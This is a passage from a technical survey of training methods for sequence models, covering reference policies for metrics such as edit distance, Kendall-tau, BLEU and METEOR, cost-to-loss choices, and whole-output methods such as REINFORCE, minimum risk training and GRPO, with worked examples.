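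Copying the reference by position fails when the output can become misaligned with it. Leblond and colleagues, who copied the reference in most of their experiments, note that after a model skips a token and writes the next one, it may be better not to repeat the token it just wrote. If the model in the example has written "the man sold his", copying by position adds a second "his" and ends two edits from the reference, while continuing with "boat" ends one edit away.

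### The Kendall-tau distance

Saparina and Osokin's proof that appending the missing tokens in reference order is optimal takes a prefix of $k$ tokens and splits the pairs in the wrong order into three groups. As before, $\sigma_i$ is the reference position of the $i$-th output token:

$$K = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\Bigg[\sum_{i<j\le k}\mathbf{1}[\sigma_i>\sigma_j] \;+\; \sum_{i\le k<j}\mathbf{1}[\sigma_i>\sigma_j] \;+\; \sum_{k<i<j}\mathbf{1}[\sigma_i>\sigma_j]\Bigg].$$

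The first sum covers pairs inside the prefix, which the model has already written. The second covers pairs of one prefix token and one missing token. The prefix token always comes first, so this sum depends only on which tokens are missing, not on how the policy orders them. The remaining sum covers pairs inside the suffix, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the missing tokens are in reference order, because no pair is then inverted.

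After "the man", the only unavoidable error is that "man" precedes "old", which is one pair in 28, or a distance of 0.036. The proof also gives the costs in closed form. Choosing a token puts it ahead of every missing token that should have preceded it, and each of these adds $2/(n(n-1))$ to the distance. The best next token is therefore the missing one that comes earliest in the correct order, and a program can find the other costs by counting, without a roll-out. Saparina and Osokin still needed roll-outs because the model completed half of their sequences.

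They used the same policy when they trained on BLEU, since SEARNN's usual policy for BLEU can repeat or omit words and so doesn't produce a permutation. This matters for their comparison of the two metrics, because the costs for both came from completions that were optimal for the Kendall-tau distance but not designed for BLEU. In the example, the policy's completion has a BLEU of 0.581, although another order of the same words reaches 0.731.

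### Edit distance

Sabour, Chan and Norouzi (2018), in *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning*, found an exact and cheap reference policy for edit distance. Let $p$ be the prefix, $s$ any completion, $r$ the reference and $r_{1:j}$ its first $j$ tokens. With $D$ for edit distance, they prove that

$$D(ps, r) \;\ge\; m(p) = \min_{0\le j\le |r|} D(p, r_{1:j}).$$

Editing the full output into the reference requires editing the prefix into some opening of the reference, which takes at least $m(p)$ edits. A completion can reach this bound by copying the rest of the reference after one of the closest openings, since the copied tokens need no edits. The optimal next tokens are therefore the reference tokens that follow the closest openings, and any other token raises the minimum total by exactly one edit.

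The prefix "the man" is one edit from each of the openings "the", "the old" and "the old man". It is two edits from an empty opening and at least two from anything longer than "the old man". The tokens that follow the three closest openings are "old", "man" and "sold", so all three are optimal next tokens. If the model writes "sold", the closest opening is "the old man sold", still one edit away, and "his" becomes the only optimal next token.

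The standard dynamic programme for edit distance computes these numbers. It fills a table with a row for each prefix of the output and a column for each prefix of the reference, deriving each entry from its neighbours. The lowest entries in a row identify the optimal next tokens for that output prefix, so one table scores every token in the vocabulary at every position in the output, without any roll-outs. The computation grows with the product of the two lengths.

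In training, the model samples a complete output and learns, at each position, to divide its probability equally among the optimal tokens. The prefixes always come from the model's own samples, even at the start of training, when its parameters are random. Sabour and colleagues tested the method on speech recognition, first on recordings of people reading the Wall Street Journal, with single characters as tokens. The error rate is the edit distance between the output and the correct transcript, measured in characters or words, as a percentage of the correct transcript's length.

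| Training method | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.6 | 10.6 |
| Scheduled sampling, best schedule | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Scheduled sampling, model's own histories only | 12.1 | 35.6 |
| One optimal token as target, chosen for the shortest output | 3.8 | 12.7 |
| One optimal token as target, chosen for the closest number of words | 3.3 | 10.2 |
| All optimal tokens as targets | 3.1 | 9.3 |

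Scheduled sampling on the model's own prefixes differs from Optimal Completion Distillation mainly in its targets, yet its word error rate is nearly four times as high. Training on those prefixes therefore helps only when the targets suit them. When several next tokens were equally optimal, training towards only one of them lost much of the improvement, and breaking ties in favour of short outputs did worse than maximum likelihood.

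On Librispeech, a set of 960 hours of audiobook recordings, the word error rate fell from 5.7% to 4.5% on the easier test set and from 15.4% to 13.3% on the harder one. With a simple implementation, each training step took at most 20% longer than under maximum likelihood. Speech recognition is a favourable case because a recording has essentially one correct transcript and researchers already judge systems by edit distance.

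*EDITOR* (2020) brought an exact edit-distance policy to translation with a model that revises a draft through insertions and repositionings. The researchers designed these operations so that the same dynamic programme finds the shortest series of edits to the reference.

### BLEU

This literature contains no tractable method for finding the BLEU-optimal completion of an arbitrary prefix. A word's contribution to the score depends on its neighbours, on how often the output has already used it and on the final length, so the problem does not split into small independent parts as edit distance does.

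Work on older translation systems gives some formal support. *Complexity of finding the BLEU-optimal hypothesis in a confusion network* (Leusch, Matusov and Ney, 2008) proves that finding the translation with the best BLEU in a confusion network, a compact representation of many alternative translations, is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm is known. *Computing Lattice BLEU Oracle Scores for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Wisniewski and Yvon, 2012) discusses the same difficulty for lattices, which are graphs whose paths are candidate translations. Both papers concern search among given candidates, whereas a policy that may write any word faces a different problem. For an empty prefix, that problem is trivial because the reference itself has a perfect score.

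Daumé and colleagues met a similar obstacle with ROUGE-2. Their summariser could add a word only after the word it grammatically depended on, which made finding the best completion intractable. They used beam search to find a good one instead. With 50 words of a 100-word summary written, the search kept the 20 most promising partial summaries as it filled in the remaining 50.

SEARNN's policy for translation is cruder and faster. It tries appending each suffix of the reference to the prefix and keeps the one that gives the highest BLEU-1. For the prefix "the man", the best suffix starts at "old" and gives "the man old man sold his boat last spring", with a BLEU-1 of 0.889. The sentence reads badly where the prefix meets the suffix because BLEU-1 ignores word order.

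Leblond and colleagues ran into cases where the best suffix by full BLEU was always the entire reference, although full BLEU seems a more faithful criterion. In the first row of the table, for example, repeating the whole sentence after "the man" gives the highest BLEU of the six, because the long run of correct word sequences outweighs the two surplus words. Such completions are little help in judging the candidate. If the policy appended the whole reference after "the man sold" and after "the man boat", both outputs would have a BLEU of 0.679, so training would not favor "sold".

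### METEOR

Because of METEOR's chunk penalty, a good completion should extend the chunk that the prefix ends with. Saparina and Osokin built a policy that keeps track of which reference tokens the output has already matched and applies three rules:

1. At the first position, write the first token of the reference.
2. If the reference token after the last matched one is still unused, write it, which continues the current chunk.
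3. If that token is already used or the reference has ended, start a new chunk with the earliest unused token.

When the model chooses a token in place of the policy, and the token matches an unused one in the reference, the policy updates its record and continues from there. After "the man", it writes "sold his boat last spring" and then the skipped word "old". This sequence, in the last row of the table, has three chunks and the highest METEOR score of the six. The Kendall-tau policy would write "old" immediately after "the man", which produces four chunks.

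Saparina and Osokin do not prove that this policy is optimal for METEOR. The policy matches only identical words, not stems or synonyms. They found that METEOR's default parameters gave the model a wrong signal, so they set their own for translation.

### What a weak reference does in translation

The learned roll-in that Chang and colleagues recommend for poor reference policies failed in SEARNN's translation experiment. Leblond and colleagues suspected that either the costs were uninformative after bad prefixes or the optimisation problem was harder, and they note that a weak reference policy hurts a learned roll-in much more than a reference roll-in. They also tried scheduled sampling on the same data, using a schedule its inventors recommended to them privately, and saw no improvement. That result fits either explanation, because scheduled sampling combines imperfect prefixes with unsuitable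 targets.

A later experiment suggests that the weak reference policy was at least part of the problem. *Fixing exposure bias with imitation learning needs powerful oracles* (Hormann and Sokolov, 2021) adapted AggreVaTe to German-English translation and focused mainly on a better reference policy for BLEU. An older statistical translation system produced a lattice of candidates for each training sentence, and a shortest-path search found the continuation with approximately the best BLEU. If the lattice did not contain the model's prefix, the policy continued from the closest partial translation in the lattice.

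The policy beat the ordinary translation model by more than 25 BLEU points when completing prefixes cut from the references, but its score fell by more than 20 points when the prefixes came from good but imperfect machine translations. The lattices held mostly sensible translations close to the reference, so they offered few good ways to continue a prefix that contained a mistake. Larger lattices did not help. Training with this policy lowered the model's test BLEU slightly, from 34.34 to 34.06, and to 33.66 after longer training.

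A reference policy can thus look excellent on correct prefixes but be of little use on the flawed ones that a learned roll-in produces. The speech results are consistent with this, since a fully learned roll-in worked from the start of training when the reference policy was exact. But speech recognition is also an easier task, and none of these experiments varied only the quality of the reference policy in translation, so a harder optimisation problem remains a possible explanation. The mixed prefixes that Saparina and Osokin used for translation limit how far a prefix can stray, whichever explanation is right.

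## From costs to a loss, and how much of the cost information is used

The loss turns the costs at each position into an update, and the choice of loss determines how much of the cost information affects the model. In the word-ordering example, tokens 2, 4 and 5 have costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A loss might use these values, only their order, or only the fact that token 2 has the lowest cost.

### Four losses

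The log loss takes the lowest-cost token $a^*$ as its target and minimises $-\log p(a^*)$, so it uses the other costs only to find the minimum. Leblond and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to maximum likelihood when the reference policy is used for both roll-in and roll-out and copying the reference is optimal, as under Hamming loss. The lowest-cost token is then always the next reference token. With an optimal reference policy, the same holds for edit distance and the Kendall-tau distance, because after a correct prefix only the next reference token can lead to a loss of zero. The log loss therefore differs from maximum likelihood only when the model generates some of the prefixes or completions.

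Leblond and colleagues thought it wasteful to use only the lowest cost, so they also tried a loss based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It converts the costs $c(a)$ of the $k$ tokens tried into a target distribution with a softmax:

$$P_C(a) = \frac{e^{-\alpha c(a)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-\alpha c(i)}}, \qquad L = -\sum_{a} P_C(a) \log P_M(a),$$

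where $P_M$ is the model's distribution over the same tokens. The scale parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly the target favours cheap tokens. Tokens with equal costs get equal probabilities.

Saparina and Osokin proposed an ordering-based KL loss that discards the cost values. It sorts the tokens from lowest to highest cost and gives the $i$-th token a target probability of $q(1-q)^{i-1}$, where $q$ is between 0.5 and 1. The last token gets the remaining probability.

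They also borrowed top-$k$ ListMLE, a loss that Xia, Liu and Li developed in *Statistical Consistency of Top-k Ranking* for tasks such as web search, where users mostly look at the first few results. Minimising it maximises the probability of picking the $k$ lowest-cost tokens in order of increasing cost, removing each token from the pool once it is picked. With $k=1$ it is the log loss. If the model gives tokens 2, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the top-2 loss is $-\log(0.3 \cdot \tfrac{0.5}{0.7}) \approx 1.54$, compared with 1.20 for the log loss.

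The table shows the target distributions for the example. ListMLE with $k=2$ is missing because it trains on an ordering rather than a target distribution.

| Loss | Token 2 (cost 0.1) | Token 4 (cost 0.2) | Token 5 (cost 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax KL, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.301 |
| Softmax KL, $\alpha = 10$ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Softmax KL, $\alpha = 200$ | almost 1 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ |
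| Ordering-based KL, $q = 0.7$ | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Ordering-based KL, $q = 0.9$ | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

### The scale parameter

At $\alpha = 1$ the target is nearly flat, which can push training in a bad direction. The gradient for each token's logit is the model's probability minus the target probability. With the model probabilities above, the gradients are $-0.067$, $0.168$ and $-0.101$, so training raises the logit of token 5, the worst choice, more than that of token 2. At $\alpha = 200$ the gradient is nearly equal to that of the log loss.

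More candidates make the target even flatter. Suppose a translation model tries 25 tokens, of which one leads to a perfect output and the other 24 lead to a score of zero. With $\alpha = 1$, the target probability of the first token is only about 10%.

Saparina and Osokin found that the softmax KL loss worked only when its scale, $\alpha$, was very large. The best values were between 100 and 1,000. Higher values brought no improvement, and values between 1 and 10 gave worse models. Leblond and colleagues had settled on 200 for translation. Saparina and Osokin conclude that the model learns only the one or two tokens with the lowest costs, and that computing the other costs, the most computationally demanding part of training, is effectively useless.

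The other roll-outs still help identify the lowest-cost token. Skipping them requires another way to find it. Shortcuts exist for edit distance and the Kendall-tau distance when the reference policy completes the sequence, but not for BLEU.

How sharp the target is at a given $\alpha$ also depends on the gaps between the costs. With the Kendall-tau distance and reference roll-outs, each candidate costs $2/(n(n-1))$ more than the one before it, where $n$ is the sentence length. Each target probability is therefore the previous one multiplied by

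$$r = e^{-2\alpha/(n(n-1))}.$$

At $\alpha = 100$, the lowest-cost token gets over 99.99% of the probability in a five-word sentence but only about 41% at the start of a 20-word one. At $\alpha = 1{,}000$, it gets 99.5% even in the longer sentence. So the conclusion about one or two tokens fits the upper end of the range of $\alpha$ better than the lower end, at least for word ordering.

Except at the last token, this target has the same form as the ordering-based one, with $q = 1 - r$. The ordering-based loss uses the same $q$ for every sentence, whereas a fixed $\alpha$ gives long sentences flatter targets than short ones. This could explain why the ordering-based loss did slightly better on word ordering.

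### How the losses compare

Saparina and Osokin trained the word-ordering models on Kendall-tau costs and the other models on BLEU costs. The table gives the Kendall-tau distance as a percentage and BLEU on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Loss | Word ordering (Kendall-tau, lower is better) | Code generation (BLEU, higher is better) | Translation (BLEU, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 15.20 | 51.46 | 38.71 |
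| Softmax KL | 14.30 | 60.69 | 40.52 |
| Ordering-based KL, $q = 0.9$ | 14.03 | 58.90 | 40.72 |
| Ordering-based KL, $q = 0.7$ | 14.05 | 59.40 | 40.53 |
| Log loss (top-1 ListMLE) | 14.15 | 59.42 | 40.28 |
| Top-2 ListMLE | 14.14 | 40.41 | 38.94 |

The log loss outperformed the softmax KL loss on word ordering, and on the other two tasks it achieved about 86% of the latter's improvement over maximum likelihood. Knowing which token has the lowest cost is therefore enough for most of the gain.

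The results have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (Dai, Xie and Hovy, 2018) trained a German-English translation model with maximum likelihood nine times, changing only the random seed. BLEU averaged 27.01 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and ranged from 26.72 to 27.27. The dataset and model were different, but if the noise here were similar, the gap between 40.72 and 40.52 would be too small to distinguish from it, while the translation improvements of 1.6 to 2.0 points over maximum likelihood would still be clearly larger.

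Top-2 ListMLE scored 11 points below maximum likelihood on code generation, a gap far too large to dismiss as noise. Saparina and Osokin do not explain it, but the form of the loss may be the reason. Suppose the model gives the best token a probability of 0.98 and two wrong tokens 0.01 each. Ranking the best token first adds only 0.02 to the loss, while ranking the second token adds 0.69. Most of the training signal then goes to separating two wrong tokens, even if they are equally bad and their order is arbitrary. Greedy decoding never uses that order. In word ordering, the token with the second-lowest cost is usually the one that belongs right after the best token, and the loss did no harm there.

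Xia and colleagues offer some theoretical support. They show that training with a loss that ranks more positions than the application needs may fail to find the best first item, even with unlimited data.

### Whether the cost values can help

The best evidence for using more than the lowest-cost token comes from the handwriting experiment by Leblond and colleagues. With a learned roll-in and mixed roll-outs, the error rate was 2.8% for maximum likelihood, 1.9% for the log loss and 1.0% for the softmax KL loss. But the training metric was Hamming loss, under which a reference roll-out gives every wrong letter the same cost. The softmax then puts most of the probability on the correct letter and divides the rest equally, as in label smoothing, an existing technique. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the smoothing rather than from information about which wrong letters are better.

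The softmax KL loss had no such advantage in spelling correction. It and the log loss both gave an error rate of 17.7% when 30% of the characters were corrupted. The log loss did better with 50% corrupted, at 37.1% against 38.1%.

Leblond and colleagues also tried losses that use the cost values more directly. One added each token's cost to its score, so that the best token had to outscore high-cost tokens by a wider margin, but it did not significantly improve on the log loss. A hinge loss with a similar margin did slightly worse than maximum likelihood, and a third loss, which weighted each token's penalty by its cost, was hard to optimise. They suspect that recurrent networks and their training techniques have developed around maximum likelihood and so work best with similar losses. If so, the cost values may contain useful information that these networks could not easily learn from.

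Bahdanau, Serdyuk and colleagues (2015), in *Task Loss Estimation for Sequence Prediction*, had more success with a loss that trains the network to predict cost values. The target for a token is how much it raises the lowest loss still achievable. After the prefix 1 3, which has an unavoidable loss of 0.1, the targets for tokens 2, 4 and 5 are 0, 0.1 and 0.2. In speech recognition without an outside language model, training with this loss reduced the character error rate by 13% relative to maximum likelihood. Even so, the version for greedy search trains only two scores at each position, one for the token the model chose and one for the best token.

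Sabour and colleagues trained only on the set of best tokens, and they report character error rates on the Wall Street Journal recordings of 3.1% for their method and 5.9% for that of Bahdanau and colleagues. Most of that difference probably comes from the models, since their maximum likelihood baseline was also far ahead. Their target is the limit of the softmax as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, which still divides the probability equally among tied tokens. The log loss picks one of them, and the ordering-based loss with $q = 0.9$ gives one tied token ten times the probability of the other. Sabour and colleagues got worse results when they trained on only one of the tied tokens, so the information about ties seems worth keeping.

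Researchers who train large language models with reinforcement learning face a similar choice between values and ranks. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to a prompt and standardises their rewards, which preserves the relative gaps between them. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) replaced these values with equally spaced ranks, from 2 for the best answer to $-2$ for the worst. On tasks such as summarisation, this reached comparable quality in fewer training steps. They argue that learned reward models are better at identifying which of two answers is preferable than at measuring by how much. But the ranks also make the updates larger, which may explain part of the speedup. With eight answers per prompt, the expected squared size of the gradient noise is 1.71 times that of GRPO.

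*RRC* (2026) argues against discarding the gaps because they determine how much each answer contributes to the update. It concludes that reward differences need to be well calibrated as well as correctly ordered. In learning to search, the gaps also depend on which policy does the roll-outs.

### When two metrics train the same model

If only the lowest-cost token matters, a metric affects training mainly by determining which token that is. Two metrics that always give the same token the lowest cost then produce the same model, even if they assign different costs to the other tokens. The table compares the Kendall-tau distance with BLEU after a correct prefix and after a flawed one, using the Kendall-tau reference policy for every completion. All outputs have the same length, and only the perfect one shares a run of three or more tokens with the reference sequence, so BLEU ranks them by how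 many pairs of adjacent tokens match.

| Prefix | Candidate | Completed sequence | Kendall-tau cost | Matching adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 | 3 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 2 | 4 | 1 2 4 3 5 | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |
| 1 2 | 5 | 1 2 5 3 4 | 0.2 | 2 of 4 |
| 1 3 | 2 | 1 3 2 4 5 | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |
| 1 3 | 4 | 1 3 4 2 5 | 0.2 | 1 of 4 |
| 1 3 | 5 | 1 3 5 2 4 | 0.3 | 0 of 4 |

After the prefix 1 2, both metrics give 3 the lowest cost but rank 4 and 5 differently. The log loss is therefore the same under both metrics, and the softmax KL loss is practically the same if $\alpha$ is large enough. After 1 3, the Kendall-tau distance gives 2 the lowest cost, while BLEU gives 2 and 4 the same cost. A reference policy designed for BLEU would complete 1 3 4 with 5 2, which keeps the run 3 4 5 intact and gives 4 the lowest cost.

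With reference roll-outs, the choice between these metrics matters mostly after the model has made a mistake. How much the choice affects training depends on how often the roll-in contains mistakes and on whether the reference policy suits the metric. When the model does the roll-outs, the metrics can also assign different costs after a correct prefix, because one metric may penalize the model's later errors more than the other does.

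## Methods that sample whole outputs and score them

Some methods sample whole outputs from the model, score each one and make the high-scoring outputs more probable. Learning to search instead compares candidate tokens at one position, which takes many completions per sentence and a rule for completing partial sequences. Sampling whole outputs removes the need for that rule, but a single score has to guide every token choice in the output.

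### The expected score and REINFORCE

The BLEU of the greedy output jumps when a different token becomes the most probable, but the average BLEU of outputs *sampled* from the model, with each token drawn at random according to its probability, changes smoothly with the probabilities. In the earlier example, after "the old man sold", the model gave "his" a probability of 0.52, which led to an output with a BLEU of 1, and "boat" a probability of 0.48, which led to one with a BLEU of 0.442. The expected BLEU is $0.52 \cdot 1 + 0.48 \cdot 0.442 = 0.732$. If the probability of "his" falls to 0.51, the greedy output stays the same but the expected BLEU drops to 0.727.

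Write $r(y)$ for the score of output $y$, which reinforcement learning researchers call the reward. The objective is the expected score, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y) = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The score $r(y)$ is a constant in the gradient because a given output has the same BLEU whatever the parameters are, and the parameters only change how often the model produces that output. The last step uses the identity $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$ to turn the sum into an average over the model's own outputs, which can be estimated from a single sample. This estimator, called REINFORCE, in effect gives a maximum likelihood update on the sampled output, multiplied by that output's score.

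BLEU is never negative, so this update pushes up every sampled output with a score above zero, including poor ones. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$ from the score. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, give the short proof that this leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled output:

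$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The table shows how far one sample pushes up the logit of "his" in the example.

| Sampled word | BLEU | No baseline | Baseline: expected score (0.732) | Baseline: greedy output's score (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| his | 1 | 0.480 | 0.129 | 0 |
| boat | 0.442 | −0.230 | 0.151 | 0.290 |
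| Average over samples | | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.139 |

Without a baseline, almost half the samples push the wrong way. With either baseline none do, and the average stays the same.

The right-hand column shows self-critical training, the method of Rennie and colleagues. The model generates one output by sampling and another by greedy decoding, and the greedy output's score serves as the baseline. Training therefore raises the probability of a sample only if it scores higher than what the model would have written at test time. This takes one extra generation and no extra network. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, found that a different baseline worked better with no extra computation. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) replaced the greedy score with the mean score of several outputs found by beam search. In the example,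 too, a baseline near the average gives the most even updates.

### Starting from likelihood

REINFORCE learns only from outputs the model samples, and an untrained model samples almost none that score well. Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to converge from random parameters in a reasonable time. They point out that an untrained model spreads probability about evenly over its whole vocabulary of roughly 10,000 words, while one trained with maximum likelihood concentrates it on about 50.

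MIXER moves from likelihood training to REINFORCE in stages. After some epochs of ordinary maximum likelihood training, the model keeps the likelihood loss for all but the last two or three words of each sentence. It samples those last words and learns from the final score through REINFORCE. Each later stage switches another two or three words from the likelihood loss to REINFORCE. For an eight-word sentence and steps of two, the likelihood loss covers the first six words, then four, then two, then none. A small linear model predicts the final score from the network's internal state at each position, and REINFORCE uses this prediction as its baseline.

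In learning-to-search terms, MIXER begins with a reference roll-in and gradually replaces it with the model's own words. Ranzato and colleagues found this gradual schedule important for all their tasks. Rennie and colleagues first copied it for image captioning but later found it gave little or no benefit there if the model had already been trained on likelihood.

### Predicting the score of each token

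Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, trained a second network, the critic, to estimate $Q(a)$, the expected final score if the model writes token $a$ next and samples the rest. The gradient of the expected score can then use every token in the vocabulary at every position:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{a} Q(a)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(a \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)\Big].$$

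$Q(a)$ is equivalent to the cost of $a$ under a learned roll-out, with the sign reversed. SEARNN measures that cost by completing the sequence, whereas the critic predicts $Q$ for the whole vocabulary at once. The predictions vary less than the scores of single samples, but any errors in them bias the gradient.

The critic receives the reference as an input, which helps because the score depends on the reference. This is possible because the critic is needed only during training. Bahdanau and colleagues compare the critic to a reference policy, with the advantage that nobody has to design it for a particular metric. This is useful for BLEU because the known reference policies for it are crude.

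The critic learns by temporal differences. Its target for a token is the immediate reward plus its own average prediction at the next position, weighted by the model's probabilities. The immediate reward is the change in the partial output's score when the token is added. Bahdanau and colleagues needed several precautions to make this work:

- They trained the generator with maximum likelihood first, and then trained the critic on its outputs while keeping the generator fixed. Two untrained networks would have had nothing useful to teach each other.
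- They computed the critic's targets with a slowly updated copy of the critic, which they found crucial.
- They penalised differences among the critic's predictions at each position, because it sometimes gave very high values to words the generator almost never chose.

They also tried using the critic only as a baseline for REINFORCE, which avoids the bias. This did slightly better than the full method in one German-English experiment but worse on a much larger English-French dataset.

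### Minimum risk training

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, start from the same objective with the sign reversed. The *risk* is the expected value of a loss $\Delta(y)$, such as the negative BLEU of the sentence. They illustrate it with three candidate translations and four models.

| Candidate | Loss | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
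|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $y_2$ | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| $y_3$ | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Risk | | −0.50 | −0.61 | −0.71 | −0.83 |

Model 1 ranks the candidates in reverse order, while Model 3 ranks them correctly. Model 4 lowers the risk further by moving more probability to the best candidate. The minimum risk, −1.0, requires all the probability to be on $y_1$, so the objective does not reward ranking the other two correctly for its own sake.

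Real models have far too many possible outputs to add up. For each source sentence, Shen and colleagues therefore build a small set $S$ from the reference and a number of samples, remove duplicates, and compute the risk as if no other outputs existed:

$$\tilde R = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, \Delta(y), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how sharply $Q$ favours the more probable outputs. At $\alpha = 0.005$, a common setting, a translation 100 million times as probable as another gets only about 10% more weight, so improbable outputs still influence training. At $\alpha = 0$, all weights are equal and the gradient vanishes. Shen and colleagues started from a model trained with maximum likelihood and found that 100 samples per sentence worked well, with no significant improvement from using more.

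The gradient of $\tilde R$ is

$$\alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, \big(\Delta(y) - \tilde R\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

so the set's average loss acts as a built-in baseline. With the probabilities of Model 3 and $\alpha = 1$, the average is −0.71. Only $y_1$ does better than that, so training raises $y_1$ and lowers both of the others, which leads towards Model 4.

Including the reference guarantees that the set contains a good translation. But *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) repeats a warning from earlier work that including it may destabilise training, because the reference can be very different from any output to which the model assigns high probability.

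They also prove that this method does not, in general, minimise the true risk. Their counterexample has three outputs and one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5.

| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $\theta$ | 1 |
| $b$ | $2\theta^2$ | 0 |
| $c$ | $1 - \theta - 2\theta^2$ | 0.5 |

The expected reward is $0.5 + 0.5\,\theta - \theta^2$, which peaks at $\theta = 0.25$, but minimum risk training with two samples and $\alpha = 1$ converges to about 0.295 from any starting point above zero.

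The difference arises because rescaling the probabilities within each set changes the objective, and because the gradient treats the set as fixed although $\theta$ also affects which sets occur. Correcting only the second problem, by maximising the average of the rescaled reward over all possible sets, gives a peak at about 0.32. This is even further from 0.25, where REINFORCE would settle because it has no such bias.

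The error in this example barely lowers the expected reward, which is 0.5605 at $\theta = 0.295$ and 0.5625 at the peak. Choshen and colleagues note that a different choice of parameter could place the two solutions arbitrarily far apart, but the rewards would stay the same. The example removes the theoretical guarantee but does not show that translation models lose much as a result. Choshen and colleagues also see a possible advantage in the method. When it lowers the probability of one output in the set, that probability moves to others in the set, so unsampled outputs do not lose any.

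### Group relative policy optimisation

Developers of large language models long relied on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which combines a critic with limits on how far each update can change the model. The critic is usually about as large as the language model itself. It is also hard to train, because the reward typically arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, the GRPO method mentioned earlier, which drops the critic. With $G$ outputs per prompt, the standardised reward of output $i$ is its *advantage*:

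$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token in output $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. If four translations have BLEU scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The group average includes the output being scored, which breaks the rule for baselines, but this only multiplies the average gradient by $1 - 1/G$ and does not change its direction.

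Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. Scores of 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68 give the same advantages as before, although those differences may be noise. If all the scores are equal, the model learns nothing from the group.

GRPO then multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability when the model wrote the output. It clips this ratio so that moving a token's probability beyond a set range in one round doesn't improve the training objective. A penalty also keeps the model close to a fixed earlier version of itself. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than related methods because the comparison within the group is its only source of information.

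Researchers have since applied GRPO to image captioning and, widely, to translation. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) lists several 2025 systems built by training language models with at least 7 billion parameters on rewards such as BLEU, COMET and COMET-Kiwi. COMET and COMET-Kiwi are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, and COMET-Kiwi does so without a reference translation.

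Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained a smaller translation model, NLLB-200, on source sentences alone. Their reward averaged COMET-Kiwi with a measure of the similarity in meaning between source and translation. They added a small constant to the standard deviation so that near-ties would not amplify noise. The method improved an independent string metric for all 13 languages tested. The reward models were trained on translated text, so the approach still depends on references, but at an earlier stage.

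### How they differ from learning to search

| Method | Credit for a token | Use of the reference answer | Usual starting point | Generations per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEARNN | Its own measured cost | Score and reference policy | Random or pretrained | 500 for a 20-word translation |
| MIXER | Score of the whole output | Score and early likelihood loss | Likelihood-trained | 1 |
| Actor-critic | Critic's prediction | Score and input to the critic | Likelihood-trained | 1 |
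| Self-critical training | Score of the whole output | Score | Likelihood-trained | 2 |
| Minimum risk training | Score of the whole output | Score and member of the set | Likelihood-trained | About 100 |
| GRPO | Score of the whole output | Score, or none | Pretrained | 64 in the original work |

REINFORCE and learning to search differ mainly in how precisely the training signal identifies a mistake. Suppose the model samples "the old man sold boat his last spring", which has a BLEU of 0.442, and the baseline is 0.732. REINFORCE then lowers the probability of all eight words, although six of them are in the right place. The correct words recover only because they also occur in better samples, so REINFORCE needs many samples to single out the error. Learning to search compares "his" and "boat" directly after "the old man sold" and attributes the error to that choice, but it requires far more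 generation per sentence.

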